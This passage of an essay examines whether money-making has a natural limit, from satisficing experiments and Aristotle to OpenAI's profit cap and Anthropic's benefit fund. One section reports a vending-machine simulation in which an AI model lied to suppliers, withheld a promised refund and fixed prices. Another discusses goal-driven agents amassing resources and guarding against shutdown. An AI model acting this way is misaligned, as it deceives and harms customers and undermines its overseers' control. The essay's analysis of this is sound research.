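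This is a good defence of a method for predicting prices. It does not help answer whether real firms ever have enough profit, because the managers on the golf course have chosen leisure over more profit. Machlup also limited his claim to competitive markets. For a monopoly, or an industry with a few large firms, he said economists need more than an imaginary firm that maximises profit.

Simon also disputed Friedman's argument that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for their purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Friedman's example was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. Simon answered that the law works well only where air resistance hardly matters, so its success does not support assumptions that are badly wrong. He added that economists can observe decisions inside firms directly, and remarked that his opponents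 accepted a merely satisfactory theory themselves while believing that businessmen maximise.

### Evidence from firms and from the laboratory

Much of the evidence that seems to support maximisation fits other theories equally well. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, as they would if they were making the most of their money. But Simon cited Gary Becker, a defender of the standard theory, who showed that many irrational ways of choosing would produce the same pattern, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Simon also reported that nobody had directly observed firms equating marginal cost with marginal revenue. Like Keen, he thought costs in many industries do not rise with scale as the standard account of competition requires. This cost pattern does not show that managers are satisfied with less profit than they could get.

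Studies of managers have the same limitation. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Dearborn analysed how businessmen had described the main problems of a company in a teaching case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. The businessmen had evidently not considered the company as a whole, as Simon's theory predicts. But people who want as much profit as possible can also overlook problems, so the study is evidence that managers' attention is limited, not that they settle for a satisfactory profit.

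Firms that stop at a satisfactory profit are hard to tell apart from firms that try to maximise it. Suppose a supermarket chain charges the same prices in rich and poor towns, although different prices would earn it more. Its managers may not know this. They may know it but think that setting prices town by town would cost more than it brought in. Or they may be satisfied with their current profit. An observer would see the same prices in all three cases, but could learn more by offering the managers a better price list that was free and ready to use. Only managers in the third case would turn it down.

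Laboratory experiments can at least record what people are aiming for. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) had 128 students in Jena act as firms in two-seller markets. The price was D minus the two firms' combined sales, where D was equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48, and production cost nothing. For each level of demand, the students chose how much to sell, predicted how much the other seller would sell, and named the profit they aspired to. The researchers counted a student's plan as satisficing if, at every level of demand, it would earn at least the profit she aspired to, assuming her predictions were right.

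Suppose a student expects her rival to sell 8 units when D is 24. Her best choice is also 8, which would earn her 64. If she chooses 6, she can expect to earn 60. Her plan for that level of demand passes the test if she aspires to 50. The definition is broad enough to cover both people who maximise and people who aim very low.

In the first twelve rounds, a computer made students revise any plan that failed. They had to change 1,044 of 4,608 entries. About two-thirds of the changes were to the aspiration, and only about 17 per cent were to the amount they planned to sell. This supports Simon's suggestion that people lower their targets when they cannot reach them, though lowering a number is also much easier than working out a better plan. Aspirations also rose over these rounds, as expected if targets follow experience.

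For the next twelve rounds, the computer still pointed out failures but let students keep their plans. More than 60 per cent of them satisficed in each round, and 48 per cent did so in at least the last nine rounds. But the students revised only 150 of the 1,368 entries that the computer marked as failing, so most of those who missed the standard evidently did not mind.

Only about 3 per cent of the students maximised, in that they chose the best amount to sell, given what they expected of their rival, and aspired to all the profit it could bring. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that the students may have been unable to work out the best choice. A student who sold 6 units instead of 8 may have miscalculated, or may have stopped thinking once 6 looked good enough. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the experimenters did not show students the better choice and let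 them switch.

The low aspirations look more like contentment, but the payment rule gave students a reason to be careful. When the researchers paid by aspiration, a student received the amount she had named if her profit covered it, and otherwise received the highest of her other aspirations that it did cover. If the rival in the example sold 9 units instead of 8, the student would earn 54. She would collect 50 if she had aspired to 50, but if she had aspired to 60 she would receive a lower figure, perhaps the one she had named for weak demand. A student who wanted as much money as possible might therefore aim low when unsure of her rival. The researchers considered this explanation and cited a related experiment with three sellers, in which participants could state several predictions and so had less need for caution. About three-quarters of those participants still set at least one aspiration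 below what they could have earned.

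## The view that money-making has no limit of its own

In *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of getting wealth, based on why people want it. People like the bakery owner who goes home after making $600 want money for some purpose, and that purpose limits how much they need. People who want money only in order to have more of it have no such limit. Critics of capitalism have repeatedly returned to this distinction.

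### Household provision and trade for gain

Aristotle held that a good life requires only a limited amount of true riches, by which he meant food, clothes, tools and other things that a household needs and can store and use. He disagreed with the poet Solon, who had written that "no bound to riches has been fixed for man". Aristotle argued that possessions are instruments, and that no craft needs instruments of unlimited number or size. A carpenter, for example, needs only enough hammers for the building work.

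Aristotle compared money-making to medicine. A doctor sets no upper limit on health, but she should give only as much medicine as health requires. A household also uses wealth as a means to something else, so it can have too much. But a trader who seeks money for its own sake treats wealth as the doctor treats health, so no amount is too much for him.

Exchange can have a limit, since families that barter wine for corn stop when they have the corn they need. Coins made trade easier, and people then learned by experience how to make the greatest profit from it. Aristotle thought people confuse managing a household with seeking profit because both involve money, and so come to believe that a household exists to increase its hoard. He thought they make this mistake because they care about living but not about living well. Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying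 them.

The philosopher Meikle argues that Aristotle was mainly criticising the goal of getting money, which many occupations share, rather than trade as such. Aristotle's story about the philosopher Thales fits this reading. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest, hired all the olive presses in Chios cheaply during the winter, and rented them out at harvest time at whatever rate he chose. Aristotle's moral was that philosophers can easily get rich but have other ambitions.

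A person with a limited use for money can still harm others in getting it, as Thales did when he made the olive growers pay his monopoly price. The ways of acquiring things that Aristotle considered natural include brigandage, and war against people he thought were meant by nature to be ruled. A household can use his argument to decide how much is enough, but not whose interests to respect. Thakkar (2025), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, argues that Aristotle also failed to extend his critique to the rest of his political theory, because he thought of a political community as an arrangement of offices.

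### Money advanced to make more money

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, cited Aristotle's distinction and restated it as two sequences of exchange. A farmer who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money goes from a commodity to money to another commodity, or C–M–C. A merchant who buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110 goes from money to a commodity to more money, or

M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM.

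The farmer has a reason to stop because he ends with something he can use and did not have before. The merchant starts and ends with money, so only the extra £10 gave him a reason to trade. Marx held that he now has "just the same inducement" to increase the £110 as he had to increase the £100. The money stops being capital if he spends it on himself, and it earns nothing if he locks it away.

Marx's argument is compatible with the economists' answer that a firm stops at its profit-maximising output. The merchant may know how much cotton to buy this month, because buying more would push up the price. Marx was concerned with what the merchant does next with the £110, which he can put into wool if he cannot profitably put it into cotton.

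The argument is weaker as a description of people. An extra £10 usually matters less to a rich merchant than to a poor one, so a merchant who plans to spend his money should have less reason to pursue more as he gets richer. Marx allowed for this by saying that a person functions as a capitalist only to the extent that the pursuit of ever more wealth is his sole motive. The bakery owner who goes home at $600 is then no counterexample, but only because she does not count as a capitalist in Marx's sense. His definition cannot establish how many owners do.

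A large company can have an unlimited goal even if none of its owners has unlimited desires. One shareholder may be saving for retirement and another for her children's education, and each would have enough at some sum. The directors do not know these sums, and the shares keep changing hands. The directors therefore pursue money, which every shareholder can use, without considering the purposes that would have set a limit.

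Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian, and his son Edward, a philosopher, applied Aristotle's idea to rich modern societies in *How Much Is Enough?* They began with John Maynard Keynes's prediction that growing wealth would let people work far fewer hours. People did become much richer, but working hours fell much less than Keynes expected. The Skidelskys argue that this happened because capitalism inflames a desire for more that has no natural end. They think people need an idea of the good life to counter that desire, and their own includes health, security, respect, friendship and leisure.

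This gives a person a way to decide how much money is enough, if she accepts something like their list. Many liberals would object to a government choosing such a list for everyone. A company has a further difficulty, because it has no life of its own to go well or badly. Its directors would have to take its purpose from somebody else, such as its founders, its owners or the people it serves.

### A fund that always does better by waiting

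A purpose outside money may not be enough to limit money-making if money can always serve that purpose better later. Suppose a charity has $1 million, its investments grow by 5 per cent a year, and a dollar will do as much good in any future year as it does now. The trustees can do 5 per cent more good by waiting a year, and the same is true every year after that. After a century they would have about $131 million and the same reason to wait, so if they always followed this reasoning they would never help anyone.

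In *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, Cliff Landesman (1995) considered trustees deciding when to spend a trust's money. Every date they might choose is worse than some later date, but never spending is worse than all of them. Landesman used the case to show that people who want to do the most good face a dilemma when there are "ever-better options, but no best choice".

A discount rate can end the wait. If the trustees discount later benefits at a rate d, the present value of spending the fund after t years is

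V(t) = $1 million × (1.05/(1 + d))ᵗ

If d is above 5 per cent, the fraction is less than 1, so the value falls with every year of delay. If d is below 5 per cent, the value rises without limit.

| Discount rate | Spend now | Spend after 1 year | Spend after 100 years | Never spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1 million | $0.99 million | $0.39 million | 0 |
| 5% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
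| 3% | $1 million | $1.02 million | $6.8 million | 0 |
| 0% | $1 million | $1.05 million | $131 million | 0 |

At a discount rate of 6 per cent the trustees should spend everything today, and at exactly 5 per cent all dates are equally good. At 3 per cent they face the same dilemma as trustees who do not discount at all. A small change in the rate can therefore switch the advice from spending everything to spending nothing. *When Time Isn't Money*, an article on charitable foundations, makes this objection to an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey assumed that grants yield a social return of 15 per cent and investments 10 per cent, which implies that a foundation should give all its money away at once. If the social return were 9.9 per cent, the same arithmetic would imply that the foundation should never make a grant.

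The trustees may have good reasons to discount. If war, fraud or bad management might wipe out the fund, they have to weigh that risk against its growth. In the example, spending now is better if the risk is more than about 4.8 per cent a year. The good that a dollar does may also fall over time. A commenter on *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a post on a forum for donors trying to do as much good as they can, points out that the world gets richer while the donor waits, so each dollar achieves less. Waiting is better only if the fund grows faster than the good done by a dollar declines.

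The post describes two ways the wait could end if practical worries did not end it. The fund could become large enough to solve all the world's problems, so that further growth has no use. This is Aristotle's kind of limit, because the purpose sets it. Alternatively, the universe could end. The trustees would then have a last possible date and so a best choice, which is to wait until just before that date.

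A donor with a more limited purpose can still fall into the trap. Suppose she cares only about people who are alive when she makes her decision, and her fund doubles every fifty years. In 2017 she decides to wait until 2067, when she can do twice as much for those of them still living. But by then other people have been born, and she cares about them too, so she waits again. Each decision makes sense on its own, but the people alive in 2017 get nothing. She could avoid this by legally binding herself in 2017 to spend the money in 2067, although she knows she will regret it when the time comes.

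Companies can face the same problem. Suppose a company can always earn 10 per cent on the money it keeps, and its shareholders discount at 8 per cent. Postponing a dividend by a year then raises the dividend's present value by nearly 2 per cent. Directors who accept that gain every year will never pay a dividend, and under the valuation formula a share that never pays anything is worth zero.

### The indefinitely postponed splurge

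The economist Tjalling Koopmans met the problem in 1965, when he studied how much a society that expects to last forever should consume and save. Many people think it unfair to give less weight to someone's welfare because she will be born later, and many also think that each person should count equally. Koopmans showed that a planner who accepts both principles has no best plan in a standard model of economic growth with a steadily growing population.

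Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why a planner for a growing population may always have a reason to delay consumption. Saving adds to a society's capital, meaning its buildings, machines and other productive wealth. This capital produces more goods each year, and the society can later run it down in a burst of extra consumption, or splurge. The more people share in the splurge, the more good it does. A country of 10 million people whose population grows by 1 per cent a year will have about 20 million people in seventy years, so a splurge that gives each person the same benefit will then do about twice as much good in total. The society has to invest enough in the meantime to maintain its capital per person, but if it waits longer, the population will always be larger. The planner therefore keeps delaying, and in the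 limit the society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

When Koopmans gave each generation equal weight regardless of its size, he found that zero was the lowest discount rate at which a best plan exists. Giving each person equal weight instead favours later generations, because they are larger, and so has the same effect as a negative discount rate. With a population growing at 1 per cent a year, a planner would have to discount each person's welfare by at least 1 per cent a year to cancel this effect. This limit on the discount rate depends on the future being endless. In a summary in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a discussant notes that a planner with a finite horizon can use a negative rate.

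In *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, Rendall (2018) denies that people who refuse to discount would get trapped in endless saving, whether they followed their principle successfully or only tried to. The principle does not recommend saving for ever, since that is worse than any plan under which people eventually consume something. But it does not identify a best plan, so a planner needs some other reason to choose one.

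Shiell's solution is to rule out any plan under which consumption per person ever falls. A splurge raises consumption for a while and then lowers it, so it is no longer available, and the planner has no reason to save for it. The society instead builds up its capital until it reaches the highest level of consumption it can sustain for ever, which economists call the golden rule. If f(k) is output per person from capital k per person, and the population grows at rate n, sustainable consumption is

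c = f(k) − nk,

because the society has to invest nk to equip its new members. Suppose f(k) = √k and n is 2 per cent. With 400 units of capital per person, output is 20, investment is 8 and consumption is 12. With 900 units, output is 30, but investment takes 18 and consumption is again 12. The best level of capital is 625, which allows consumption of 12.5.

This stopping point is an amount that is enough. Earlier generations agree to save, and later ones must consume no more than the golden rule allows. Shiell accepts that "more is not always better" under this objective. The planner's original goal set no limit, so the limit comes from an idea of what generations owe one another, as the critics of limitless money-making would expect.

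### Whether one may simply choose enough

The charity's trustees might reply that they can pick a year and be content with it. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a general version of this reply, arguing that a rational person may choose something good enough even when she could have something better without giving anything up. After a good lunch, for example, she may turn down a free snack she would have enjoyed, simply because she is satisfied. Slote goes further than Simon, whose decision-makers settle for less because looking for more is difficult.

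Philip Pettit, another philosopher, objected that a person who admits that one option is better, and can have it without giving anything up, needs a reason to choose the other. Without a reason, her choice is irrational. If she has one, such as that the snack would spoil her dinner, the snack was not the better option after all. Michael Byron made the related criticism that settling for enough can be rational as a way of pursuing a person's wider aims, but then it does not replace the goal of doing as well as possible overall.

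Pettit's objection is strong when there is a best option. It is less useful to Landesman's trustees, because whatever they choose, a better option is available, and a rule against choosing in that situation would forbid every choice. They are entitled to pick some year, but they still need a reason to pick one year over another, and the needs they want to meet are the obvious source of one.

A firm can usually answer Pettit differently, because extra profit usually comes at someone's expense. The earlier firm, which faces a price of 100 − q dollars and a cost of $20 a unit, can earn at most $1,600 a day, but its owner thinks $1,200 is enough. She can earn that by selling 60 units at $40 each, and the customers' savings are a good reason to give up the other $400.

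But she can also earn $1,200 by selling 20 units at $80 each. She would give up the same $400, but serve a third as many customers and charge them twice as much. To choose between the two options, she needs to know why she is giving up the profit, not just how much profit is enough.

### Why a target may not stop an artificial agent

People who design artificial agents have looked for goals with a stopping point because they worry about what a very capable system might do in pursuit of an unlimited one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that giving an agent a target, instead of telling it to get as much as it can, may not make it stop. An agent told to make a certain number of paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may go on counting, checking and gathering resources to make success more certain.

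The problem lies in how such an agent compares its options. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to any outcome in which its bank account holds at least $1,000 at the end of the year, and 0 to any other. Its expected score is then the probability of reaching the target, and it chooses whatever makes that probability highest. Suppose also that a bill will arrive before the end of the year, and that the bill is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $4,000. If the agent has built up a balance of B dollars, between $1,000 and $5,000, the probability that it will still have $1,000 after paying is

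(B − 1,000)/4,000.

With $3,000 the agent has an even chance of success, so it keeps earning until it has $5,000. A real agent would also have to consider that it might have misread its balance, that its owner might switch it off, or that the bank might fail. If it gives these possibilities any weight, it has a reason to guard against them. A person who wanted $1,000 would stop because further precautions would take time and effort that she values, but the agent stops for that reason only if its designers also made it value time and effort.

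The designers might instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. An agent that carries out the first such plan does stop, as Simon's house seller does. But the rule doesn't specify which acceptable plan to choose. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one effective way to reach a target is to become a maximiser or build one. An agent that checks only whether a plan is good enough has no reason to reject that one, so the designers would have to rule it out separately, along with any other harmful plan that met the standard.

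The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it searches. It starts with a set of plans that people might ordinarily follow and a probability for each. It ranks the plans by how well they are expected to do, keeps the best fraction q of them (measured by probability), and picks one of those at random. With 100 equally likely plans for running a shop and q at 10 per cent, it picks at random from the best ten. When q is 100 per cent, the agent behaves as people ordinarily would, and lowering q towards zero brings it closer to a maximiser.

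This method limits how much more dangerous the agent can be than the people it imitates. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with, so for any measure of harm that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from ordinary behaviour)/q.

If one in a million ordinary plans would be a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q at 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

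The guarantee is weaker for common kinds of harm. Suppose 2 per cent of shop managers would fix prices with their rivals, and doing so is very profitable. All of those plans may be among the best tenth, so the quantilizer could fix prices 20 per cent of the time. Risks also add up over repeated choices, so an agent that runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe a thousand times has about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one. For new tasks, designers may have no safe record of human behaviour to start from. A quantilizer also does not treat any amount of profit as enough, since it chooses from the most profitable tenth of plans however much they earn.

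### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when given a profit goal. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and is scored on how much money it makes. In one test, described in a 2026 report, Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers to get better terms, and coordinated prices with rival machines in a version with several sellers.

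The model was told to make money without being told how much was enough, and was also invited to use any means, so the result cannot show which part of the instruction led to the dishonesty. Researchers could learn more by telling the same model to earn a stated amount and then stop, and by separately varying whether they told it to deal honestly. It would also matter whether the model believed the customers were real.

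BioBlue (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) came closer to testing for a stopping point. Some of its tasks asked language models to keep a quantity near a target over many rounds, so too much was a failure as well as too little. Others asked them to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or to balance several goals. The models often did well at first but later began increasing one quantity without limit, especially when balancing more than one goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compared this to a runaway optimiser.

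The early success suggests that the models had understood the instructions. But a language model's earlier moves are part of its input for the next one, so it may have begun to repeat a pattern. The drift would then be a fault of memory or attention, not evidence that the model preferred more to less. The researchers also used highly simplified tasks and small models that other systems have since overtaken.

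Neither experiment shows how a company would behave with a profit target. A company has directors who can change the target, employees who can refuse an order, and shareholders and courts that may object to the result. In each simulation, a model had a goal that nobody inside the simulation could revise. The findings apply more directly to a company that lets an AI agent set its prices or deal with its suppliers. The directors might decide that the company has earned enough, but the agent would keep pursuing its goal until someone changed its instructions.

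## The view that a limit can be written into contracts and charters

Founders who want to limit money-making can bind themselves in advance, as the donor with the doubling fund could have done in 2017. They can write the limit into a contract or charter while large profits are still hypothetical and investors lose little by agreeing. OpenAI did this in 2019, but six years later it agreed with its investors to remove the limit.

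### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the original non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Any profit above these caps would go to the non-profit.

A person who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. That could still be a meaningful limit, because OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, recalls how OpenAI's leaders described the stakes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in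 the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that much. In physics, an event's future light cone is every place and time that a signal from it could reach. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI would return all but a fraction of the value to the world.

The high multiple also compensated investors for risk. An investor who thought the company had a one in fifty chance of reaching the cap, and expected to get nothing back otherwise, would on average double her money. Once the company has succeeded, the same cap looks far more generous than it did when she invested.

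The cap set an amount that counted as enough for each investor and specified who would get the rest. It did not limit what OpenAI itself could earn.

Press reports later said that OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the rise compounds, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes

100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619 times

after ten years. If each rise is instead 20 per cent of the original cap, the figure is 300.

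A cap that rises at a compound rate is much less likely to be reached. Suppose the cap is 100 times what an investor paid and rises by 20 per cent a year, while her stake is worth 50 times what she paid and grows by 15 per cent a year. After ten years the cap is about 619 times what she paid and her stake about 202 times, so the stake has fallen from half of the cap to about a third. A stake that starts below such a cap can reach it only by growing faster than 20 per cent a year.

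### What a capped investor wants

Suppose an investor has put 10 into a company and can receive at most 1,000, with anything above that going to a non-profit. The company has to choose between a safe plan that will pay her 1,000 and a risky one that has an even chance of earning 3,000 or nothing. She is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average payoff.

| Average payoff to | Safe plan | Risky plan |
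|---|---|---|
| The investor, without a cap | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| The investor, with a cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| The non-profit, if she has a cap | 0 | 1,000 |

The cap shifts her preference from the risky plan to the safe one, because with it she would bear the full loss if the risky plan failed but receive only a third of the gain if it succeeded. This could be a benefit in a company whose failures might harm other people.

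The benefit disappears if the payoffs stay below the cap. If the safe plan pays 400 and the risky one has an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, she prefers the risky plan with or without the cap, since it pays 500 on average. The paper mill's investors had no financial reason to oppose the filter while their limit was $6 million a year. If the charter had set the limit at $20 million, the filter would have cost them $3 million a year and they would have fought it. OpenAI's first investors were also below their cap until they had made 100 times their money.

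A cap on the investor's return passes the residual claim to the non-profit. As the last row of the table shows, the non-profit should then choose the risky plan if it considers only its income. A cap can therefore make investors more cautious while giving the non-profit above them a financial reason to take risks. Lenders and shareholders disagree about risk for the same reason, since a lender gains nothing from profits beyond what the company owes her. The non-profit may care about more than its income, and whether that matters depends on who makes the decisions.

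A cap also covers only the payments that count as returns. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold it computing power as well, and revenue from such sales does not count towards an investor's cap.

### What replaced the cap

OpenAI completed its change to a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap. Obsolete reports that the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and that Microsoft received a stake worth $135 billion. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion and that Microsoft held 27 per cent. That left 47 per cent for employees and the other investors. The Foundation will receive more shares, in an amount OpenAI did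 not disclose, if the company's value grows more than tenfold within fifteen years.

Critics say this was far too little. Zvi Mowshowitz called the arrangement the greatest theft in human history. He argued that the non-profit should have received 20 to 40 per cent for its control of the company alone, before counting its claim to all profits above the caps. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had perhaps transferred more of what the public was entitled to into private hands than any charity before it.

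The size of the loss depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped claims totalled $1 trillion, and investors would have received that amount before the non-profit received anything.

| Total value to divide | Non-profit's share under the caps | Value of a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
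| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The non-profit does better with the shares up to about $1.35 trillion, beyond which the caps would have given it more. Obsolete based the top figure on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the additional shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at $5 trillion, which would not close the gap.

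The reported 20 per cent annual rise in the cap weakens the critics' case in the middle of this range. If the rise compounds and applies to every claim, $1 trillion of capped claims grows to about $6.2 trillion in ten years. The non-profit would then receive nothing from a company worth $5 trillion, and would do better under the caps than with its shares only if the company were worth more than about $8.4 trillion. At $30.9 trillion, it would still receive about three times as much under the caps as from its shares. The critics are right about the kind of success the cap was written for, provided that OpenAI would have kept to the cap.

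OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, defended the exchange on other grounds. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) argued that the change would let the company raise the capital it needed, and that the non-profit's resources would grow with the company. When the deal closed, Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". He announced that it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks.

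This defence is strongest on timing. Under the caps, the non-profit might have waited decades for its first dollar of surplus, whereas it can sell shares or borrow against them much sooner. Taylor also called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever, but that does not answer the critics, because a rich charity can still have sold something for less than it was worth. The complaint about control is harder to assess, because OpenAI maintains that the non-profit kept control and so never sold it.

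Altman gave a different reason for removing the caps, writing that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replied that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would press for their removal only if they thought such success was a real possibility. Competition makes any one company less likely to reach its caps, which is a reason to worry less about the caps but not much of a reason to abolish them.

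Obsolete goes too far in treating expected success as the only possible motive for removing the caps. OpenAI may one day want to sell shares to the public, and buyers would find it hard to value a company whose investors all had different caps. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because of its non-profit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales answered that a limit of 100 times the capital invested hardly restricts fund-raising. But some investors cared enough about the caps to secure the right to demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI kept them, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, approved its remaining $22.5 billion as the restructuring went through.

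### Limits set by law

A company and its investors can renegotiate a limit they agreed between themselves, but not one set by statute. A legislature can still change a statutory limit, as Britain did with the community interest company, a form of business that Parliament created in 2004 for enterprises meant to benefit a community.

Such a company may pay its private shareholders no more than 35 per cent of its distributable profits in dividends. Until 2014 there was also a limit on the dividend from each share, which by then was 20 per cent a year of the sum paid for the share. A person who had put in £1,000 could receive at most £200 a year, and once she received that, she gained nothing from higher profits. The government removed this limit to help the companies attract investors. Under the remaining 35 per cent rule, shareholders always gain from more profit, just as the owners of an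 ordinary company do. If distributable profit doubles from £100,000 to £200,000, the most they can receive rises from £35,000 to £70,000.

A dividend limit alone would be easy to get around, because profit kept in the company makes its shares more valuable. The owners could wait, then close the company and divide its assets. The law prevents this with an asset lock. If the company closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and anything left over goes to a charity or another company with the same restriction.

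Utilities offer a longer record. A company that owns the only electricity network in a city could charge very high prices, so American regulators have traditionally let it collect its running costs plus a set return on its capital. If C is running costs, K is the capital invested and s is the allowed rate of return, its permitted revenue is

R = C + sK.

If investors could earn a rate r on similar investments elsewhere, the company's economic profit is

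R − C − rK = (s − r)K.

This formula limits the rate of return but not the amount of profit. If s is higher than r, the company can increase its profit by investing more. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed this out in 1962, and economists call the resulting bias towards capital the Averch–Johnson effect.

Suppose a utility can do a job with workers who cost $10 million a year, or with equipment that costs $150 million and, for simplicity, never wears out. Investors need an 8 per cent return, so the equipment costs $12 million a year and the workers are cheaper. But the regulator lets the utility earn 10 per cent on the equipment. That brings in $15 million a year, $3 million more than investors need, while the utility earns nothing on the workers because customers only repay their wages. It therefore buys the equipment, and customers pay $15 million a year for a job that could have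 cost them $10 million.

A regulator could avoid this by setting s equal to r, but nobody knows r exactly. If s is too low, investors will not pay for new power lines. The Supreme Court held in 1944 that the return should be high enough to attract capital, much as Owen Young had said of General Electric's shareholders. A cautious regulator therefore has reason to set s slightly too high.

Economists have disagreed about how large the effect is. In the 1970s, studies of American power stations by Robert Spann and Léon Courville found a bias towards capital, while one by William Boyes did not. Paul Joskow noted that regulators reviewed prices only occasionally, so a utility that cut its costs could keep the savings until the next review. The simple theory leaves out this incentive to economise.

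Some states later stopped regulating power stations in this way and others did not, which gave researchers a better comparison. Steve Cicala (2015) compared the two groups and found that, after deregulation, coal-fired stations tended to use less capital-intensive methods of cutting sulphur pollution, as Averch and Johnson would predict. They also paid substantially less for their coal. Managers may bargain less hard when customers repay whatever they spend, which would explain the coal savings more easily than a preference for capital would. Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis have since found that utilities with higher allowed returns go on to own more capital. The evidence now favours a real Averch-Johnson effect, alongside other kinds of waste.

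OpenAI's cap had a weaker form of the same flaw. The cap was a multiple of the sum invested, so an investor who reached it could raise her limit by investing more. But no regulator promised her a return on that money, so she had less reason than a utility to invest in things the company did not need.

### Agreeing to share a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. They measured profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their example uses brackets, like an income tax. The last column below assumes a gross world product of $100 trillion.

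| Part of annual profit, as a share of world product | Share given away | Amount given if the company fills the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $9 billion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $1.8 trillion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | Half of each further dollar |

A company that made $150 billion would give away $0.5 billion. One that made $2 trillion would give away $209 billion, or about a tenth. One that made $20 trillion would give away about $6.8 trillion, or a third. Because the brackets grow with the world economy, inflation alone would not push a company into a higher bracket.

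The company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it has a reason to earn more at any level of profit. Like the 25 per cent tax in the earlier example, the clause doesn't change which level of output is most profitable. It might discourage risky investment, because shareholders would bear all of a loss but give up part of an exceptional gain.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies might sign a windfall clause because its expected cost is low when they sign. If a company has one chance in a thousand of owing $209 billion in a given year, the expected cost is $209 million, and discounting reduces it further if the year is far off. The company also gets goodwill straight away. But if the company does come to owe the money, it has a strong reason to escape the promise. OpenAI's cap lasted six years and ended before anyone was known to have reached it. A windfall clause would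 need someone with both the power to enforce it and a reason to refuse a renegotiation.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has chosen to share its growth without capping anyone's return. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) announced that the company would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI's effect on jobs.

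Anthropic did not disclose the baseline at the time, as Sultan and Shah noted for Reuters. After the shares began trading in November, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by the news site TechCrunch that the baseline was the offering price of $83 a share, which would put the next step at about $124.50. The 5 per cent amounts to some 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total and a company worth about $1.4 trillion, which is closer to the $1.5 trillion in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* than to the $2 trillion that other outlets reported.

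It is less clear whether stockholders have approved the transfer. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the fund had received the shares, but WFTV still described the 5 per cent as a plan.

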